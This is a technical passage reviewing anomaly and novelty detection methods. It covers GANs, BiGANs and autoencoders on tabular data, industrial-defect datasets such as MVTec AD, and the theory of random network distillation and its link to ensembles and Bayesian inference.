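Aarrestad and colleagues suspect that the methods with many settings, including ALAD, were fitted too closely to the first set of signals. That seems likely for ALAD, since its two entries were the best of 96. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the flow's performance also fell sharply, without any large search over settings. The secret signals were also different, and at least one seems to have been much harder to detect than any in the first dataset.

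All eight variants that did well on both datasets included a network trained to give a fixed output for seen data, and none used reconstruction error or a discriminator. Deep SVDD, for example, learns to output the same list of constants for every seen input, and its novelty score is its output's squared distance from those constants. Random-network error is related, but its target is the output of a random network instead of constants. Aarrestad and colleagues could not explain why fixed targets worked so well.

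### How many labels may a method use?

Most users have no secret dataset, and few or no labelled anomalies for choosing settings. In their study of 35 tabular datasets, Škvára and colleagues found that a GAN's lead over nearest neighbours disappeared when they used fewer labels for this. Their average ranks show the effect on all six methods, with 1 as the best possible rank:

| Labels used to choose settings | Nearest neighbours | Isolation Forest | Autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | GAN | Feature-matching GAN |
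|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole test set | 3.94 | 5.63 | 3.47 | 2.07 | 3.90 | 1.99 |
| All training data, with some anomalies added | 3.13 | 4.61 | 3.63 | 2.84 | 4.46 | 2.33 |
| The top-scoring 5% of that data | 2.57 | 4.07 | 3.24 | 2.73 | 4.90 | 3.49 |
| The top-scoring 1% | 2.14 | 3.53 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 4.97 | 4.30 |

The feature-matching GAN fell from first place to fifth and nearest neighbours rose from fifth to first, although neither method had changed. The plain autoencoder stayed third or fourth throughout. Two average ranks must differ by about 1.27 to be statistically distinguishable. By that standard, a deep model beat nearest neighbours only when the experimenters used the test labels to choose settings, a practice Škvára and colleagues call "obviously cheating". With the fewest labels, nearest neighbours beat both GANs by a clear margin, but its lead over the two autoencoders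 was not statistically significant.

These results apply only loosely to BiGANs, because neither GAN had an encoder. The published formula for their novelty score compares each input with a sample generated from a random code unrelated to that input, whereas a BiGAN tries to reconstruct the input.

The same group's larger study, *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors*, tested 26 methods on 40 tabular datasets as well as image datasets. The researchers tried up to 100 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, training more than 1.3 million models. They then chose settings in two ways. The first used a validation set that contained half of the known anomalies. The second used only normal data. In that case, the classical methods kept their standard settings, and for each deep method the researchers chose the model that gave normal data the lowest novelty scores.

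On tabular data, the one-class support vector machine ranked first with labelled anomalies, and nearest neighbours ranked first without them. With labels, support vector machines, nearest neighbours, flows and variants of autoencoders took all of the top 11 places. No GAN reached the top 11, not even f-AnoGAN, which is the closest of the 26 methods to a BiGAN. It is a successor to AnoGAN that replaces the slow search with an encoder.

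The reversal was more extreme on the photograph datasets CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The feature-matching GAN ranked first by a large margin when the researchers could use labelled anomalies to choose settings, and last when they could not. Even its best AUROCs were only 0.72 and 0.74. The researchers suggest that, with enough labelled anomalies, choosing settings becomes a kind of supervised training, with the settings acting like learned weights.

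Many methods did significantly worse when the researchers chose settings using a validation set with only a few labeled anomalies than when they used normal data alone. The support vector machine was especially prone to this, probably because its settings were fitted to the particular anomalies available.

The support vector machine's success with labels also explains some of the reported results in which newer methods outperformed it. Most earlier papers had used one standard kernel (the function that measures similarity between inputs) and few other settings. When the researchers restricted the method in this way, its average rank worsened from 2.9 to 8.1 and its AUROC dropped by 0.06 on average.

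The researchers also ranked the methods by the share of anomalies caught at a false-alarm rate of 5% and got the same order as with AUROC. This is consistent with the collider results, because 5% is 500 times higher than the strictest rate in the Dark Machines challenge, and at that level the measure has much more in common with AUROC. The differences between many methods were small. The researchers estimate that they would need another 51 tabular datasets to separate the support vector machine from the variational autoencoder with statistical confidence.

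### No labels at all

Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2023), in *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data*, ran 32 methods, including ALAD, on 52 tabular datasets. They averaged each method's AUROC over a range of sensible settings rather than choosing one, so no method could benefit from a single lucky combination. They left three datasets out of the analysis because nearly every method did badly on them.

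| Method | Mean AUROC | Place out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Isolation Forest | 0.773 | 1 |
| Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour | 0.769 | 2 |
| Autoencoder | 0.720 | 14 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.710 | 17 |
| ALAD | 0.569 | 29 |

The autoencoder's lead over ALAD was statistically significant. Bouman and colleagues suggest two reasons why ALAD and several other neural detectors did poorly. The first is that these methods were not designed for tabular data. This doesn't fit ALAD well, since its inventors tested it on network and medical records from the start. The second is that complex methods need different settings for each dataset, which is consistent with the GAN results in both Škvára studies.

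The test also differs from strict novelty detection because the detectors trained on all the data, anomalies included, and then scored the same records. Anomalies were not always rare, and made up 75% of the records in one dataset, on Parkinson's disease. A BiGAN or an autoencoder can learn to reproduce anomalies in its training data, so these figures may understate how well either would do after training on normal data only. Alvarez and colleagues, who did train on normal data, found a much smaller gap between ALAD and a plain autoencoder.

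The autoencoder's performance depended on the kind of anomaly. Bouman and colleagues found that the datasets fell into two groups. In the larger group, the anomalies seemed to be mostly "global", lying in regions where data of any kind are sparse. The autoencoder ranked seventh there, with a mean AUROC of 0.782, compared with 0.588 for ALAD. The other 12 datasets seemed to contain mostly "local" anomalies, which are isolated only relative to nearby dense clusters. The autoencoder dropped to 25th on these, three places above ALAD, and nearest neighbours ranked first. Local anomalies lie close to normal data, and an autoencoder often reconstructs such inputs well.

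## Factory parts: models that fail to copy normal objects

A reconstruction score can also fail because the model copies normal inputs badly, which gives them high scores and causes false alarms. This is a common problem with BiGANs, whose generator often produces a good normal object that differs from the one in the input.

Budianto, Nakai and colleagues (2020), in *Dual-encoder Bidirectional Generative Adversarial Networks for Anomaly Detection*, trained a BiGAN on every handwritten digit except 0, and it reproduced some normal digits as different normal digits. Carrara, Amato and colleagues (2020), in *Combining GANs and AutoEncoders for Efficient Anomaly Detection*, found a subtler copying error in photographs of manufactured parts. A BiGAN's copy of one normal part was slightly rotated, which was enough to give the part a high score.

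When the score compares pixels, a small misalignment can raise it more than a defect does. Suppose a normal part has a black edge, 100 pixels long and one pixel wide, on a white background. If the copy is perfect except that the edge is shifted one pixel to the side, 200 pixels are wrong: the 100 the edge left and the 100 it now covers. If another part has a black scratch 60 pixels long and the copy leaves out only the scratch, 60 pixels are wrong. The normal part would score more than three times as high as the scratched one.

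### Why the copy is a different object

A BiGAN's discriminator classifies pairs of images and codes, so it never receives an input together with its copy. The encoder and generator are guaranteed to invert each other only at the optimum, which training rarely reaches.

Suppose the normal data are images of screws lying at every angle, and the encoder gives a screw at 30 degrees a code that the generator turns into a screw at 35 degrees. Both images are realistic and the code is typical, so the discriminator can tell the two image-code pairs apart only if it has learned, to within five degrees, which angle belongs to that code. If it hasn't, the encoder and generator get no signal to correct the error. ALAD's extra discriminator, which compares inputs with their copies, is one response to this problem.

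The generator may also produce too little variety, a fault called mode collapse. It then cannot produce a good copy of some normal inputs from any code, however well the encoder works.

### The MVTec AD dataset

*MVTec AD* (Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues, 2019) has become the standard test for detecting defects in manufactured goods. It has 5,354 photographs in 15 categories, of which five are textures, such as carpet and leather, and ten are objects, such as screws, pills and zippers. Each category has between 60 and 391 training images, all free of defects. The test set has 467 defect-free images and 1,258 defective ones, covering 73 types of defect, such as scratches, dents and missing parts. The researchers made the defects by hand to look realistic and marked the defective pixels. These unseen images are therefore much more like the training images than a photograph of a ship is like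 one of a horse.

The comparison covered AnoGAN, two autoencoders and a "feature dictionary". AnoGAN searches for the best code for each image. One autoencoder used squared pixel differences, and the other used structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small windows. The feature dictionary compares image patches with typical normal ones, using features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Every threshold was set using only defect-free images.

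The table averages their results over the categories. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of defect-free images passed and the share of defective images flagged, so guessing gives 0.5. Pixel AUROC measures how well a method ranks defective pixels above normal ones.

| Method | Balanced accuracy, textures | Balanced accuracy, objects | Pixel AUROC, textures | Pixel AUROC, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
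| Autoencoder, squared error | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Autoencoder, SSIM | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| AnoGAN | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Pretrained feature dictionary | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Both autoencoders beat AnoGAN on every average. The squared-error autoencoder passed 93% of good hazelnuts and flagged 84% of defective ones, while AnoGAN passed 83% and flagged only 16%. AnoGAN also falsely flagged 59% of the good screws, which lay at random angles, compared with 2% for the squared-error autoencoder.

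Bergmann and colleagues observed mode collapse in AnoGAN's generator, which often produced nearly the same image from every code. AnoGAN did better on bottles and pills, which vary less, but it could not reproduce the coloured speckles on normal pills and flagged them as defects. A BiGAN could have the same fault, and its encoder, which AnoGAN lacks, could also choose the wrong code.

A model that copies normal parts poorly can miss defects instead of raising false alarms. AnoGAN passed 98% of good cables but caught only 7% of defective ones. A threshold set on defect-free images has to exceed nearly all of their reconstruction errors, so poor copies raise the threshold and let defects through.

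The autoencoders had failures of their own. They produced blurry copies of fine textures, and the SSIM version flagged every good piece of leather.

### Consistency BiGAN

Carrara and colleagues tried to fix the misaligned copies by adding a direct penalty for them. Their consistency loss is

L_C = |x − G(E(x))| + |z − E(G(z))|

where each term is a sum of absolute differences. The first compares an image with its copy, and the second compares a code with the code recovered from its generated image. The encoder and generator then minimise

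(1 − α) × (adversarial loss) + α × L_C

With α at 0, this is a pure BiGAN. With α at 1, the discriminator has no influence, which leaves an autoencoder trained on both images and codes. (One sentence in the paper gives these endpoints the other way round, but the formula and the experiments agree on this order.)

The best values of α were 0.0001 for objects and between 0.00001 and 0.0001 for textures. Even weights this small matter because the consistency loss is a sum over many values. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values. If the copy is off by 0.1 on average, the image part of L_C is about 4,900, and an α of 0.0001 reduces it to about 0.5. Carrara and colleagues probably used test results to choose α, since they mention no other defective images and MVTec AD has none outside its test set.

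The novelty score is the same as in the first BiGAN detector, in its feature-matching form. Carrara and colleagues trained a separate model for each category. They scored objects whole, but divided textures into patches and used the highest patch score. These are the AUROCs, with some of the categories that differed most:

| Category | Pure BiGAN | Consistency BiGAN | Plain autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
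| All textures | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| All objects | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| All 15 categories | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Grid | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Hazelnut | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Toothbrush | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Screw | 0.46 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Zipper | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.87 |

The comparison with the pure BiGAN is more reliable, because Carrara and colleagues ran both models themselves and only had to set α to 0 to get the pure BiGAN. The consistency loss raised the AUROC in 14 of the 15 categories, which is strong evidence that poor copying had lowered the BiGAN's AUROC. The exception was zippers, where the defects were small compared with the normal variation in the fabric border. Both models copied good and damaged zippers badly.

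The advantage over a plain autoencoder is much smaller. Carrara and colleagues took the autoencoder's AUROCs from another paper, so the training and test procedures may differ. The near-tie on objects depends on screws, without which the Consistency BiGAN would lead by 0.74 to 0.70.

The paper's balanced accuracies are 0.76 for the Consistency BiGAN, 0.71 for the squared-error autoencoder and 0.55 for AnoGAN, but they aren't directly comparable. The two BiGANs were scored at the best possible threshold for the test images, while the figures for the autoencoder and AnoGAN come from the original MVTec AD experiments, which set thresholds without any defective images. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, and by that measure the Consistency BiGAN leads the autoencoder by only 0.02.

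### A second encoder

Budianto and colleagues suspected that a BiGAN copies badly because its code doesn't keep enough information about the input. They added a second encoder, which takes the generator's copy and learns to recover the code that the first encoder gave the original. They also penalised pixel differences between an input and its copy, and between the input and the result of passing it through the encoder and generator twice.

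When each handwritten digit was held out in turn, the new model beat its rivals on most digits. It did badly when the unseen digit was 1, because it copied 1s as accurately as the normal digits. This is the usual weakness of autoencoders, and the change made to improve copying had brought it back. On CIFAR-10, with one class unseen and the other nine treated as normal, the model's AUROC was only about 0.61.

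The researchers also tested both models on brain scans, with tumours as the unseen feature:

| Score | BiGAN | Dual-encoder BiGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel and discriminator terms combined | 0.286 | 0.632 |
| Discriminator's output alone | 0.787 | 0.861 |

The BiGAN's combined score ranked most pairs backwards. The second encoder and the new losses improved both scores. Better copying probably doesn't explain the gain, because the dual-encoder model's copies of healthy scans looked worse than the BiGAN's. Lengthening the code from 20 numbers to 100 raised the AUROC of the discriminator's output to 0.927.

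The combined score may also have had the wrong weights. Budianto and colleagues give the pixel term a weight of 0.1 and cite AnoGAN for this value, but AnoGAN applies it to the discriminator term.

### Are GANs better than autoencoders?

In *Adventurer*, Liu and Liu (2025) use a BiGAN's novelty score to reward a learning program for reaching unfamiliar situations in games and robot simulations. To explain why a BiGAN should do this well, they say GANs are "empirically superior as deep generative models" to autoencoders, citing "Bergmann et al., 2019".

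Their reference list shows that they mean *Improving Unsupervised Defect Segmentation by Applying Structural Similarity To Autoencoders* (Bergmann, Löwe and colleagues, 2018), which appeared in conference proceedings in 2019. Its experiments compare four autoencoders, and no GAN, on images of a nanofibre material and two woven fabrics. Three use per-pixel error: a plain autoencoder, a variational one, and one with an added feature-matching loss. The fourth uses structural similarity (SSIM).

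On the nanofibres, switching from squared pixel error to SSIM raised the pixel AUROC from 0.688 to 0.966, and the gains on the fabrics were similar. The variational autoencoder was no better than the plain one, and feature matching helped only on the nanofibres. Bergmann and colleagues criticise autoencoders that treat pixels as independent, as Liu and Liu report, but they propose a better loss for the autoencoder and describe GANs as prone to mode collapse and harder to train.

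The 2019 paper that introduced MVTec AD did test a GAN, but the autoencoders performed better on most objects. Neither paper supports the claim that GANs are superior. Liu and Liu's own experiments are evidence that doesn't depend on this citation.

### Detectors that compare pretrained features

The detectors that now lead on MVTec AD compare features from large pretrained networks instead of pixels. These features are lists of numbers that describe the shapes and patterns in each small patch of an image. PatchCore, a widely used detector, stores the features of defect-free images in a memory bank. It scores each patch of a new image by the distance to its nearest match in the bank, so an image with one very unusual patch gets a high score. *SuperADD* (2026) builds on the same design, which needs no retraining when a factory introduces a new product. In other detectors, the score is the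 error of a network trained to reconstruct the pretrained features or to imitate the pretrained network.

These methods have nearly solved MVTec AD. CodeSOTA's *MVTec AD* leaderboard (2026) lists image-level AUROCs of 0.996 for SimpleNet and 0.991 for both PatchCore and EfficientAD. Reconstruction remains competitive. The method in *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) reached 0.990 with one model for all 15 categories.

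Even a simple autoencoder does well when it reconstructs pretrained features. In *Tensor-to-Tensor Models with Fast Iterated Sum Features* (2025), one with a code of 32 numbers had an average AUROC of 0.973, versus 0.75 for the plain autoencoder in the Consistency BiGAN comparison. Its score was the average of the ten largest errors across 784 image positions. Averaging all 784 errors lowered the AUROC to 0.926, probably because a small defect affects only a few positions.

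Detectors trained from scratch, such as the push-and-pull autoencoder of Yamaç and colleagues (0.713), are still much weaker than pretrained ones on one-class CIFAR-10. Pretraining helps a lot on this test because ImageNet includes many kinds of dog, bird and truck, so a network pretrained on it has already learned to recognise most of the classes that count as unseen.

### Harder inspection tests

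Scores near 1 on MVTec AD don't carry over to every inspection task. In *ADPretrain* (2025), five detectors using ordinary pretrained features had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.92 on MVTec3D, another set of industrial objects. Features pretrained for anomaly detection improved nine of the ten results.

*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced eight harder tasks because the best methods on older datasets often differed by less than one percentage point. The new images include transparent and overlapping objects, products that vary a lot even without defects, and extremely small defects. The best existing methods averaged below 60% on AU-PRO, which measures how much of each defective region a method finds across a range of false-alarm rates.

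A 2025 competition used this dataset with hidden test labels and at most two submissions a week, which made it hard to tune settings on the test set. Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Reality*, report the F1 scores for marking defective pixels, under the lighting used in training and under a mix of familiar and new lighting:

| Method | Training lighting | Mixed lighting |
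|---|---|---|
| ISVL (winner) | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperAD (memory bank, fourth place) | 47.8% | 43.2% |
| MSFlow (best earlier method under training lighting) | 21.8% | 9.0% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with an AUROC of 0.99 on MVTec AD, because F1 requires a threshold and this task requires locating each defect exactly. Four of the five valid entries, including the winner, built on INP-Former, which reconstructs only the normal content of an image.

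Changes in lighting can also cause false alarms, because a good part under a new lamp looks different from the training images. In the mixed lighting test, MSFlow lost more than half its F1 score, while ISVL lost only about 4%. The competitors had extensively used training images altered to imitate changes in lighting.

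## Random-network error: the digit test and the theory behind it

Random network distillation (RND) scores an input by how badly one network imitates another that has never been trained. Some factory detectors score images in the same way, but the network being imitated has already trained on a large set of photographs. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced RND for reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. In some games, rewards are so rare that random actions almost never reach one, so the researchers gave the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations and measured unfamiliarity by the imitation error.

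### Imitating a random network

RND uses two networks, the target and the predictor. Both take the same input and output a list of k numbers.

1. Set the target's weights at random and never change them.
2. Set the predictor's weights at random too, independently of the target's.
3. Run the seen data through both networks, and adjust the predictor by gradient descent to bring its outputs closer to the target's.
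4. Score any new input by the squared gap that remains.

With f for the target and f̂ for the predictor, the score is

‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences over the k outputs. If the target outputs (0.4, −1.2) for an image and the predictor outputs (0.5, −1.0), the score is 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05.

The target's outputs have no meaning, but they give the predictor a fixed answer to learn for every input, without labels. The predictor should get the answer nearly right for inputs like those it trained on, and the method relies on it doing worse on other inputs. Scoring an input takes one pass through each network.

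Burda and colleagues note that prediction error can also work as an exploration bonus when the target is zero for every input instead of a random network's output. An untrained network's outputs are not zero, so training has to bring them to zero on the seen data and may leave them further from zero elsewhere. Deep SVDD, which did well in the Dark Machines challenge, also trains a network towards constant outputs.

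The inputs need more careful scaling than usual because the target's weights never change, whereas an ordinary network can enlarge its weights during training if its inputs are very small. If all pixel values lay between 0 and 0.01, the target would give nearly the same output for every picture, and the predictor could match it with a nearly constant output. Burda and colleagues warn that the target's outputs would then carry little information about the inputs. They subtract the mean of each input value, divide by its standard deviation, and clip the result to the range −5 to 5. Both networks receive the same scaled input.

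Clipping after this scaling makes a value 6 standard deviations above the mean identical to one 600 standard deviations above it, so the score can't reflect the difference. A pixel that hardly varies in the seen data has a tiny standard deviation, so even a slight change in the pixel can push its scaled value to the limit of 5.

The score has no natural unit either. Burda and colleagues found that its size can vary greatly between games and during training, so they continually rescaled the bonus. A threshold for one trained pair of networks will not suit another, so each pair needs its own, set using held-out data of the kind it was trained on.

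### Four sources of prediction error

A network's prediction can be wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with novelty. Burda and colleagues list four sources of error:

| Source | Why the error is high | Does RND remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | The predictor trained on few similar inputs | No, this is the novelty signal |
| Stochasticity | The right answer is partly random | Yes |
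| Model misspecification | The input lacks necessary information, or the predictor cannot represent the answer | Yes |
| Learning dynamics | Training fails to find the best predictor available | No |

Many earlier exploration bonuses rewarded an agent for failing to predict what would happen next, which caused trouble when the environment was random. Such an agent could get stuck in front of a television showing static, because it would never learn to predict the next frame and would keep earning the bonus however familiar the static became. RND predicts a fixed function of the current frame, so the same frame always has the same target.

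The television may still attract the agent for a while, because every frame of static is new and the error falls only as the predictor generalises from some frames to others. But RND's prediction problem is learnable, unlike predicting the next frame of static.

RND removes misspecification if the predictor can represent the target. When the two networks have the same architecture, the predictor could in principle have the target's weights and make no errors.

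In an appendix, Burda and colleagues point out that an autoencoder also avoids error from stochasticity, because the right output for an input is the input itself, but does not necessarily avoid error from misspecification. If its code is too narrow to hold all the detail in a photograph, the error stays high however many similar photographs it trains on. This probably contributes to the complexity bias that gave sharp photographs higher scores than blurred ones. Burda and colleagues also tried the autoencoder's error as an exploration bonus, and it helped, though less than RND.

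The fourth source is harder to deal with. An input seen in training may still have a high score because training stopped too early, and that score looks the same as one caused by novelty. One alternative is to measure how much the prediction improves after training on an input, since an error that cannot be reduced brings no improvement. Burda and colleagues rejected this because it required too much computation at scale.

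### Zeros and a second digit

Burda and colleagues used the MNIST handwritten digits to test whether the error tracks novelty. They trained the predictor on a mixture of 0s and one other digit, then measured its mean squared error on held-out examples of that other digit. They repeated this, each time replacing more of the 0s with the second digit so that the training set stayed the same size. The 0s represent situations an agent has met many times, and the second digit represents situations it has rarely met.

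The error on the second digit fell as the training set included more examples of it. The paper plots a curve for each digit, averaged over ten random seeds, but doesn't give the underlying numbers.

The total was fixed, so the fall in the score cannot come from a larger training set. Each curve also follows a single digit, so it does not matter that some digits may be easier to imitate than others. The result is good evidence that including a kind of input more often in training gradually lowers its score.

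The digit test is weaker evidence that the score would reliably flag unseen inputs. The chart plots the average error on the second digit but not the error on held-out 0s, so readers can't tell how much the two sets of scores overlap. The test is also fairly easy because most digits look quite different from a 0.

### The perfect imitator

One objection is that a powerful enough training method might find a predictor that matches the target on every input. The score would then be zero everywhere, including on inputs unlike anything in the training data. At least one such predictor exists, because the predictor can represent the target and could therefore be an exact copy of it.

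Burda and colleagues reply that the digit test shows standard gradient-based training does not generalise this far. The reply depends on the fourth source of error, the failure of training to find the perfect solution. RND works only as long as this failure occurs and is worse on unseen inputs than on seen ones.

A test on small images of digits can't show whether this remains true with more training or more varied data. When the researchers ran more copies of a game at once, they kept the predictor from training too fast by discarding part of the extra data, so that the bonus would fade at the same rate as before. With 1,024 copies, the predictor trained on about 3% of the data. The bonus should fade for familiar situations, but this precaution shows that it depends on how much the predictor trains as well as on what it trains on.

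Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023), in *Self-supervised network distillation*, report that the novelty signal disappears over time as the predictor adapts, a problem they describe as a form of generalisation. They also found that RND detected only large changes in a game's screen, while small ones were "almost invisible to it". They attribute this to the target, whose random features give similar screens nearly the same output, so they train the target as well to make those outputs more distinct. The predictor then has a harder function to learn and adapts more slowly, but the target's output for a given input is no longer fixed.

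Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, measured how well the error matches the number of times an input occurred in training. Ideally, they argue, the score should be the same everywhere before training, and proportional to 1/√n after it, where n is the number of occurrences. They treated the scores across a set of inputs as a probability distribution and computed its KL divergence from each ideal:

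| Comparison | RND | Several random targets |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, with equal scores | 0.038 ± 0.025 | 0.007 ± 0.006 |
| After training, with 1/√n | 0.095 ± 0.041 | 0.048 ± 0.039 |

The second column shows their own method, which keeps several random targets. Each time an input occurs in training, the method picks one of these targets at random for the predictor to match. After n occurrences, the best prediction is the average of the n picks. Its typical distance from the average of all the targets shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the distance can help estimate n.

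The estimate of 1/n is unreliable when n is small. Suppose there are two targets, which output 1 and 3 for some input. Their average is 2, the average of their squares is 5, and their variance is 5 − 2² = 1. For a prediction p, the estimate of 1/n is (p² − 4) / 1. After one occurrence, p is 1 or 3, so the estimate is −3 or 5. These average to 1, the correct value, but neither is close to it. Yang and colleagues therefore add a second term, the squared distance between the prediction and the average of the targets, which is more dependable for rare inputs.

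The lower divergence after training is only modest evidence for the new method, because the difference is about as large as the spread of either figure. Also, an alarm only needs unseen inputs to score higher than seen ones, so its score doesn't have to follow 1/√n. It could give the same score to an input seen 50 times and one seen 5,000 times.

### A linear example

An invented example with linear networks can be solved by hand. Each input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂). The target network has weights (2, 3), so its output is 2x₁ + 3x₂. The predictor network starts with weights (0, 0). In every training input, x₂ is 0.

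Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input value it multiplies. The second input value is 0 in every training example, so the second weight never changes. The first weight changes until it equals the target's first weight. The predictor therefore ends with the weights (2, 0), and its squared error is (3x₂)², or 9x₂².

| Input | Error before training | Error after training |
|---|---|---|
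| (1, 1) | 25 | 9 |
| (100, 0.1) | 40,120 | 0.09 |
| (100, 0) | 40,000 | 0 |

The error after training depends only on the distance from the first axis. If the training inputs lay between −3 and 3 on that axis, the point (100, 0) would be far from all of them but still get the lowest possible score. Bouman and Heskes proved that a linear autoencoder has the same problem.

The table also shows that the errors differed widely before training. Yang and colleagues prove that if a linear predictor and target draw all their weights independently from the same normal distribution, the expected starting error is proportional to the input's squared length. An input can therefore have a high score just because its values are large. Training removes this effect only in directions in which the training data vary.

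The objection about perfect imitation applies even more strongly to the linear case than to an autoencoder. If the training set also includes (1, 0.1), only the weights (2, 3) fit all the data, so a predictor trained to completion would have zero error on every input. An autoencoder with a one-number code, by contrast, would still copy most inputs badly.

Stopping training early would leave some signal. If the seen data vary 100 times less in the second direction than in the first, and the two values are uncorrelated, the gap in the second weight closes 10,000 times more slowly. After a moderate amount of training, the predictor would be accurate along the first axis but still wrong away from it. More training would remove even that signal.

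The size of the score also depends on chance. If the predictor had started at (0, 3) instead of (0, 0), it would have ended at (2, 3) and failed to flag any unseen input. A network with many outputs has a separate set of random weights for each one, so a few chance matches have little effect on the total. But more outputs would not help flag (100, 0), because each would have zero error there.

### The link with ensembles

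Nonlinear networks are much harder to analyse, and for several years the main argument for RND was an analogy with ensembles. A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Their outputs tend to be similar where the data determine the answer and to differ elsewhere, so the variance of the outputs can measure uncertainty. The drawback is having to train many networks.

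In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) use an ensemble in which each member's output is the sum of a trained network's output and a fixed random network's output. They prove that this approach is efficient for linear representations and show that it also works with non-linear networks.

Burda and colleagues noticed that if the correct answer is always zero, the trained network has to cancel the fixed network's output, which amounts to imitating it with the sign reversed. Each of the k outputs in RND is therefore like one member of such an ensemble, except that the outputs share their hidden layers. The average squared gap estimates the ensemble's variance, provided the ensemble is unbiased.

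*Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (2020) gave this kind of score a firmer basis by showing that uncertainty estimates from random networks never fall below those of a hypothetical Bayesian algorithm, and that they shrink to zero as the data grow. The first result is only a lower bound, so an estimate could satisfy it and still be much too high.

### What happens in infinitely wide networks

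Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced the analogy with an exact result in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*. They studied networks in the limit of infinitely wide layers, where training is simple enough to solve.

The theory's main tool is the neural tangent kernel, written Θ(x, x′), which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output for another. It is the dot product of two gradients of the output with respect to the weights, one taken at x and the other at x′. In an ordinary network the kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes during training, but in an infinitely wide network it is the same for any random start and stays constant throughout training.

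The gap between target and predictor then has an exact formula. Let X stand for all the training inputs. After complete training,

final gap at x = starting gap at x − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ × starting gaps at X

The subtracted part is the gap at x predicted from the gaps at the training inputs. If x is a training input, the prediction is exact and the final gap is zero.

The formula also reproduces the linear example, where the kernel is x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′. The only training input is (1, 0), where the starting gap is 2. At (1, 1) the starting gap is 5 and the kernel is 1, so the final gap is 5 − 1 × 2 = 3, and its square is 9. At (100, 0) the starting gap is 200 and the kernel is 100, so the final gap is 200 − 100 × 2 = 0.

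An ensemble follows the same formula, except that a member's starting output replaces the starting gap. The difference between one trained member and the average of all possible members is the member's starting output at x, minus the part predictable from its starting outputs at X. The starting gap is the difference between two independent random networks, the predictor and the target, so its variance is twice that of one network. The expected squared error of RND is therefore twice the variance of the ensemble.

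Zanger and colleagues omit this factor of two in one equation, which sets the expected squared error equal to the ensemble variance, but they divide by two in their proof and include the factor in a later theorem. A constant factor doesn't affect AUROC, because it leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged, but it would matter to anyone reading the score as a variance.

The later theorem shows that, for RND with K outputs, half the mean squared error at any input has the same probability distribution as the sample variance of an ensemble of K + 1 networks. A single network with many outputs can thus stand in for many separately trained networks. In the infinite limit, its outputs are statistically independent even though they share hidden layers.

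The score follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom, where K is the number of outputs, and its standard deviation is √(2/K) times its mean. That ratio is 141% with one output, 50% with eight and about 6% with 512, so an RND detector with only a few outputs would rank many inputs wrongly by chance.

The theory also helps answer the objection that the predictor could learn to imitate the target perfectly. In an infinitely wide network, the individual weights barely move during training, so the predictor does not become a copy of the target. Training on a finite set generally leaves part of the initial gap between the two networks at a new input, even when training is complete. But the theory doesn't guarantee that the remaining gap is larger for unseen kinds of input than for held-out examples of the kinds seen in training. Like an ensemble, RND gives a low score to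 an unseen input on which the ensemble's members would agree.

A random target seems to add little in this setting. If the target always outputs zero, only the predictor's starting output contributes to the gap, and by the same formula the expected squared error equals the ensemble variance. A random target only doubles that error. Any larger advantage over a constant target must come from how finite networks train. One possible reason is that a finite network can learn to output zero everywhere by shrinking the weights of its last layer, but has no such easy way to imitate a random function.

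### A target that gives a Bayesian answer

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible functions, and updates it to fit the data. The variance of the resulting posterior at an input is the uncertainty that remains there. The variance of an ordinary deep ensemble does not in general correspond to a posterior, even with infinitely wide networks. Its formula contains both the neural tangent kernel and a different kernel that describes how the outputs of untrained networks at different inputs vary together. The formula for a posterior's variance uses the same kernel in both places.

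Zanger and colleagues make the two kernels match by changing the target. The neural tangent kernel is the sum of a part from the weights of the last layer and a part from all earlier weights. The part from the last layer is the same as the kernel for untrained outputs, so the predictor's random start already supplies it. The target has to supply the rest. For each input, the new target does the following:

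1. Compute the gradient of the untrained predictor's output with respect to every weight.
2. Multiply each entry by its own random number, drawn once and then kept fixed, using zero for the weights in the last layer.
3. Add up the products.

The predictor trains to match this target as usual. In the infinite limit, the variance of its final error is

Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Θ(X, x)

which is exactly the posterior variance of an infinitely wide network with the neural tangent kernel as its prior. The first term is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is how much the data reduce it. There is no factor of two.

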